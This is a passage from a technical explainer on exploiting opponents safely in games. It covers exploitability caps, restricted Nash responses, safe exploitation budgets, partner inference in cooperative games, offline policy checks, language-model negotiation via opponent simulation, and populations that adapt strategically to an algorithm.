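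### The price of a wrong model in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and a round is worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. Against this opponent, paper earns an average of 0.25 a round, rock earns 0, and scissors loses 0.25. The best response is to play paper every time, but this has an exploitability of 1, as does always playing rock. Playing the three moves equally often has an exploitability of 0 but earns an average of 0.

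If the developers cap exploitability at 0.1, a strategy that plays rock with probability 1/3, paper with probability 1/3 + 0.1, and scissors with probability 1/3 − 0.1 earns 0.05 a round. The more obvious compromise, playing paper with probability 0.1 and otherwise choosing equally among the three moves, is just as exploitable but earns only 0.025 a round.

The reason is easiest to see with $r$, $p$ and $s$ as the program's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. An opponent who always plays scissors wins $p-r$ a round, and one who always plays paper wins $r-s$. The cap applies to both amounts. The compromise makes $p-r$ equal to 0.1 but leaves $r-s$ at zero, so it uses only half of the risk that the cap allows. The program's earnings against the rock-heavy player are

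$$\frac{p-s}{4}=\frac{(p-r)+(r-s)}{4},$$

which can't exceed $0.2/4=0.05$ under the cap.

Suppose the program expects the opponent to favour rock, but the opponent favours scissors. Always playing paper then loses 0.25 a round, and both capped strategies lose 0.025. The better capped strategy earns twice as much as the other when the model is right, and loses the same amount when the opponent favours scissors instead.

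### Restricted Nash response

A designer can also start from how far to trust the model. In a restricted Nash response, as Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, describes it, the program assumes that the opponent follows the model with a certain probability and otherwise plays the best counter to the program's own strategy. If $c$ is that probability, the confidence parameter, and the value of the game is zero, the program chooses the policy that maximises

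$$c\,U(\pi,\hat\theta)-(1-c)\,\varepsilon(\pi),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the model of the opponent and $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the policy's exploitability. With $c=0$ the program plays an equilibrium strategy, and with $c=1$ it plays the best response to the model.

Against the rock-heavy player, playing all three moves equally often is the best choice for any $c$ below 2/3. When $c$ is between 2/3 and 8/9, the program should play paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third and scissors never. This earns 0.167 a round, which is two-thirds of what always playing paper earns, and is a third as exploitable. When $c$ is above 8/9, the program should always play paper.

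Every restricted Nash response is also the best response to the model under some cap on exploitability. The cap is easier to control than $c$. In this game, raising $c$ from 0.66 to 0.67 raises exploitability from 0 to 0.33, so a designer who sets $c$ by intuition may get a much riskier program than intended.

The calculation has to cover the whole game, which is difficult in poker. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2011) introduced a version that samples parts of the game instead. The sampling version learned faster than the original method in small games. In two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, its strategies won more from flawed opponents than equilibrium play did.

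### Staking only what the opponent has given away

A program that caps its losses at 0.1 a round can still lose 100 over 1,000 rounds. Safe exploitation is stricter because it requires the program's expected total to be at least what equilibrium play would guarantee. The program can therefore risk only what it has already gained from its opponent's mistakes.

Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, trace the idea to a 2004 method by McCracken and Bowling, which gives the program a small extra allowance every round. The allowance shrinks over time, so the average loss per round vanishes in an endless match, but the program can still fall behind in a short one. Ganzfried and Sandholm removed this weakness in 2015. Their program starts with a budget $k$ of zero, plays only strategies whose exploitability is at most $k$, and updates the budget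 after every round:

$$k_{t+1}=k_t+U(\pi_t,\tau_t)-v.$$

Here $v$ is the value of the game, and $\tau_t$ is the most damaging strategy that fits what the opponent did in round $t$. In games with hidden cards, the program therefore assumes that the opponent would have played any other hand in the most damaging way.

The budget never grows in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Every move earns zero on average against a program that plays all three moves with equal probability, so the opponent can't make a mistake that adds to the budget. A strictly safe program therefore wins nothing on average from the rock-heavy player, however long they play.

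Suppose that players can also forfeit a round by running out of time, and the opponent does so once. The budget rises to 1, which is enough for the program to play the capped strategy from the earlier example. The budget then goes up by 0.2 when the opponent plays rock and down by 0.1 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.05 a round if the model is right. If the opponent switches to scissors, the budget runs down and the program returns to equal play, having lost no more on average than the opponent had given it.

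The budget depends on the expected payoff of the program's mix of moves, regardless of the round's actual result. A program that plays the three moves equally and wins twenty rounds by luck still has no budget to risk.

In large games, developers know only approximate equilibria, which are already somewhat exploitable. Jeary and Turrini replace $v$ with the worst-case payoff of the program's starting strategy. The program can then start from any strategy and exploit opponents, but its guarantee is only as good as that strategy's worst case. For example, if the starting strategy can lose up to 0.1 a round, the program may treat any payoff above −0.1 as a gift.

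The same bookkeeping would help the bargaining program handle counterparties who imitate cooperators. Suppose it makes several deals with the same counterparty, and the payoffs in the table apply to each deal. The floor is 3 per deal, the payoff from Guarded. Testing earns 8 against a cooperative counterparty, which is 5 above the floor. After three such deals the program is 15 above the floor and can risk one Trusting deal, which would earn 13 less than the floor if the counterparty cheated. Even then, the four deals would earn 14 in total, compared with 12 from using Guarded each time.

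### Twenty-four flawed poker players

Li and Huang combined a model of the opponent with a cap on exploitability in July 2026. Their program plays Leduc hold'em, the poker game with six cards, and works as follows:

1. It counts how often the opponent takes each action in 12 kinds of situation. It flags a habit only when the confidence interval for a frequency lies more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals remain valid however often the program checks them.
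2. It builds a model of an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy apart from the flagged habits. For each habit, the model uses the smallest deviation that the interval allows.
3. It calculates restricted responses for several values of $c$ between 0.1 and 0.9, with a variant that applies $c$ at every decision.
4. It calculates the exact exploitability of each response before playing it and rejects any above 0.150.

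The program repeated these steps at six points in each match of 800 hands. Li and Huang tested it on 24 flawed opponents, with ten random seeds for each. Twelve opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the other twelve strayed slightly from the equilibrium everywhere. The table shows the average gain in chips per hand over the last fifth of the hands, where each player puts in one chip before the deal:

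| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 |
| Best response, opponent's strategy known | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Cautious probing, then full best response | 0.034 | Not calculated |
| Best response to the learned model in half of hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, $c$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response, $c$ adjusted under a cap | 0.209 | 0.150 |

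With its cap, the program earned 18% of what it would have earned with a perfect model, at about 2.5% of the exploitability. Most of the shortfall probably comes from what the program hadn't learned rather than from the cap. The method that plays the best response to the learned model in half of the hands gained 0.227, so playing that response in every hand would have gained about 0.45. By that rough estimate, the incomplete model accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the program's gain of 0.209 and the 1.169 possible with a perfect model.

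The fourth and fifth rows use the same learned model and confidence of 0.5, but one is 14 times as exploitable as the other. An equilibrium strategy often leaves several actions almost equally good, so a slight change in the opponent can make one of them best. A full best response then takes that action every time, which an opponent can easily punish. Playing the best response half the time only halves the damage. Computing the restricted response takes this punishment into account in the choice of each action.

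Adjusting $c$ added little to the average gain compared with fixing it at 0.5. The schedule is useful mostly because it enforces the cap. On a subset of six opponents, a fixed $c$ of 0.7 earned 0.235 but had an exploitability of 0.248, and a designer would not know this in advance.

Li and Huang also tested the program against opponents that adapted. One opponent calculated the best counter before every hand and won at most 0.063 a hand from the capped program, but an average of 1.79 from the uncapped one. Another opponent posed as a weak player and then switched to the best counter. The capped program lost an average of 0.009 a hand to this opponent, and the uncapped one lost 1.25. The cap holds even when the model is wrong, because the exploitability calculation doesn't use the model. But the cap applies to each hand, so it still allows an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands.

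The main difficulty is gathering enough evidence. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the program needs roughly 1,000 observations to be sure, but 800 hands provide only tens for each kind of situation. In a separate test with the twelve subtly flawed players, the program exploited one of them after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. The problem is worse in rare situations. In a larger version of the game, Li and Huang tested three opponents who made glaring mistakes in a seldom-reached position. A best response would have earned at least 1.30 a hand, but the program earned nothing.

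The method also needs a game small enough that exploitability can be calculated exactly. Go is too large for that, so developers can only find lower bounds by searching for attackers.

### Partners whose strategy the agent has to infer

Exploitability isn't defined when both sides can gain, so for these games Ganzfried suggests assuming that the other player tries to hurt the program with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise acts in its own interest. In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach a one-lane bridge. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. In one equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10% of the time. This strategy remains good while $\epsilon$ is at most 10%. Above that, the program should always swerve.

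In cooperative games, the larger risk is usually that the agent misunderstands its partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) addresses this risk with a method called TALENTS. The researchers recorded many agents playing a version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits. They trained a neural network to compress each stretch of play into a short list of numbers, the latent strategy, and to predict the player's next actions from it. A clustering algorithm then grouped the latent strategies into types. The cooperating agent trained with simulated partners of every type and was given each partner's type.

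With a new partner, the agent has to work out the cluster for itself. It predicts the partner's next action under each cluster and shifts weight towards the clusters that predict well. If there are $K$ clusters and $\tilde w_c$ is the weight of cluster $c$ after this update, the agent then adjusts the weight to

$$w_c=(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

This adjustment, called fixed share, keeps every cluster's weight at or above $\alpha/K$, so the agent can revise its beliefs quickly. The program in the earlier example kept trusting a counterparty through 24 defections in a row because of that counterparty's long good record. With fixed share and $\alpha$ at 1%, it would stop after four defections and lose 12 instead of 72. A larger $\alpha$ makes the agent react faster but causes more false alarms.

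The researchers tested the agent with 12 held-out partners in four kitchens. In three of the kitchens, it scored higher than two other methods with each of three training populations. With the population most like the test partners, it averaged 842 in the open kitchen, compared with 574 for an agent that trained with generated partners but didn't identify types, and 470 for one trained directly with the population. In the fourth kitchen, where each cook has fixed duties, it scored 57 and the directly trained agent scored 79. The researchers think too many of the simulated partners were incompetent there, which left the agent with little reward to learn from.

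They also recruited 119 people online, each of whom played one four-minute round with each of the three agents. Teams with the TALENTS agent scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent, and people rated it more fluent and trustworthy than the directly trained agent. Judging by the reported statistics, only about 86 people remained in the score comparison, and about 64 in the ratings, after the researchers excluded inactive participants and those who failed attention checks.

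According to the paper, an agent with a novel partner will do no worse than the best response to the most similar strategy from training. But the mathematical guarantee only covers how well the agent predicts the partner's actions, so it doesn't limit how many points the team could lose. The agent also can't tell when a partner fits none of its clusters. The researchers acknowledge that it can only generalise to partners who behave somewhat like those in the training data.

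### Choosing a new policy from old records

An agent that adapts during play exposes its first partners to its mistakes. Developers can instead use past records to check a new policy before anyone plays with it. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that takes a set of candidate policies and a requirement, such as a minimum rate of agreement with teammates. The algorithm calculates a lower confidence limit on how well each candidate meets the requirement. Among the candidates whose limit is high enough, it returns the one with the highest estimated reward. If none passes, it returns "no solution".

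The guarantee covers the requirement developers set, which may not be an improvement in reward. To guarantee an improvement at the chosen confidence level, they can require a higher reward than the current policy earns.

The records come from an old policy, so the algorithm has to reweight them. Suppose the old policy offered a large deal 20% of the time and a candidate policy would offer one 60% of the time. Each recorded large deal counts three times. The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions, so a record with ten large deals in a row would count 59,049 times. A few such records can dominate the estimate. Zorzi and colleagues reduce this problem by predicting the outcomes with a model of the environment and the teammates' types. They use the weighted records only to correct the predictions. If the list of types is wrong, the estimates get noisier but stay correct on average.

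The algorithm needed a lot of data in larger tasks. In a simple coordination game with ten states, it sometimes found an acceptable policy with only 20 recorded episodes. In a two-player version of blackjack and in a foraging game, it needed about 5,000 before it regularly returned a policy. Picking the candidate with the highest estimated reward often broke the agreement requirement in the coordination game and in blackjack. In the foraging game, where the requirement was a minimum reward, this simpler method also stopped choosing bad policies at around 5,000 episodes. The algorithm's main benefit there was that it returned no policy when it had less data.

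The reweighting is valid only if teammates behave the same way whichever policy the agent uses. Zorzi and colleagues kept their simulated teammates fixed, but a customer who learns that a program has become more trusting may behave differently.

### Simulating the other side during a negotiation

Language models can adapt to an opponent without retraining by reading the record of earlier encounters, but in practice they often don't. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate a sale 20 times in a row. In most cases the results of the last five negotiations were about the same as those of the first five, although the models could see the full history. The researchers also tried seven prompts that gave the models different personalities, and none was best against all the others.

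Their method adds a second language model that plays the opponent. It summarises the opponent's habits from past negotiations and predicts the opponent's replies. Before each message, the agent generates five strategies, writes a message for each, and simulates the rest of the negotiation with the stand-in opponent. It then sends the message with the highest simulated payoff. When the stand-in is unsure how the opponent would reply, it is instructed to predict a reply that favours the agent, which encourages the agent to try new approaches.

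Liu and colleagues tested opponent simulation with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in two roles in each of two games, selling an item and exchanging resources. It produced the largest average gain in 11 of the 12 combinations, though some margins were tiny and each result is an average of only ten runs. Asking a model to run the simulations within its own reasoning did worse than using a separate opponent model in 11 of the 12. Giving the models more time to think sometimes lowered their payoffs. All of these models are now well behind the strongest ones.

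The paper also derives a limit on how much an agent can lose by relying on an inaccurate stand-in for the opponent. On a scale where the highest possible payoff is 1, the published limit is the sum of the stand-in's prediction errors over the opponent's turns, but the loss can be twice that. Suppose the stand-in gives two replies equal probability and the real opponent always chooses the first, an error of 0.5. If one offer earns 1 after the first reply and 0 after the second, and another offer does the reverse, the agent may pick the wrong offer and lose the full 1. In a negotiation with five opponent turns and an error of 0.1 on each, the published limit is 0.5, but the loss could be as high as about 0.8.

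Unlike Li and Huang's calculation, the method does not cap the loss. It beat three kinds of opponent that used their own learning techniques, but none was trained to mislead the stand-in. A counterparty could mislead it by giving way easily in small negotiations and then holding firm in a large one.

### Populations that react

All of these methods adapt to individual opponents, but the population can also adapt to the agent. *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows* (Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in Colombia where people misreported information to get a better score on the poverty index the government used to distribute aid.

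Conger and colleagues model a population and an algorithm that adapt to each other. Each person has attributes, such as a credit history, and gradually changes them to get a better result from the algorithm. People also influence one another, and the model penalizes the population for moving away from its original state. Meanwhile, the algorithm keeps retraining on the current population. Conger and colleagues prove that the two sides settle into a steady state if their goals align. If their goals conflict, the proof requires that the penalty is large enough and that one side responds instantly to the other.

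In simulations where a classifier's interests conflicted with those of the people it classified, a population that started as a single group split in two, with one part crossing the classifier's threshold and the other staying behind. Developers who tracked only the population's average would miss the split. When the classifier was retrained slowly, more people crossed the threshold at first, but some moved back after it caught up, and the final state was the same as with faster retraining. The model had a single attribute and used no data from real people.

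In another simulation, one classifier chose a threshold of 2.2 and never changed it, although 1.5 was best for the initial population. It ended up with a lower loss than a classifier that kept retraining.

The bargaining program shows how that can happen. In the earlier example, exploiters make up 10% of counterparties if the program always uses Trusting and 2% if it always uses Testing. Suppose their share rises linearly between these values as the program uses Trusting in more of its deals. When it uses Trusting in about 46% of deals, exploiters reach 5.7% and the two policies earn the same, so retraining no longer changes the mix. The program earns 7.06 in this steady state, less than the 7.28 it would earn by committing to Testing.

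A reaction of this kind makes older data less useful. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, distinguish a classifier's error on the original population from its "induced risk", the error on the population that results from its use. In one of their examples, a loan applicant notices that the lender's formula penalises debt more than it rewards savings, and uses savings to pay off part of the debt.

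They prove that when a classifier is applied to two populations, the larger of its two error rates is at least half the difference between the change in the true share and the change in the share it flags. For example, if the share of exploiters rises by 10 percentage points and a screening program keeps flagging the same share of counterparties, its error rate must be at least 5% either before or after the change.

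Collecting more records before release doesn't solve this. With 10,000 encounters recorded while the program used Testing, the developers could estimate the 2% share of exploiters to within about 0.3 percentage points, but they would still have no evidence about the 10% share that Trusting would attract. As Chen and colleagues point out, developers can't observe how a policy changes the population until they deploy that policy.

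Before release, the developers can only make assumptions about the reaction. Chen and colleagues suggest working out the results under several plausible reactions and planning for the worst. Releasing the program to a few customers would provide real data, but the results would probably be too optimistic, because fewer exploiters would have heard of the program by then.
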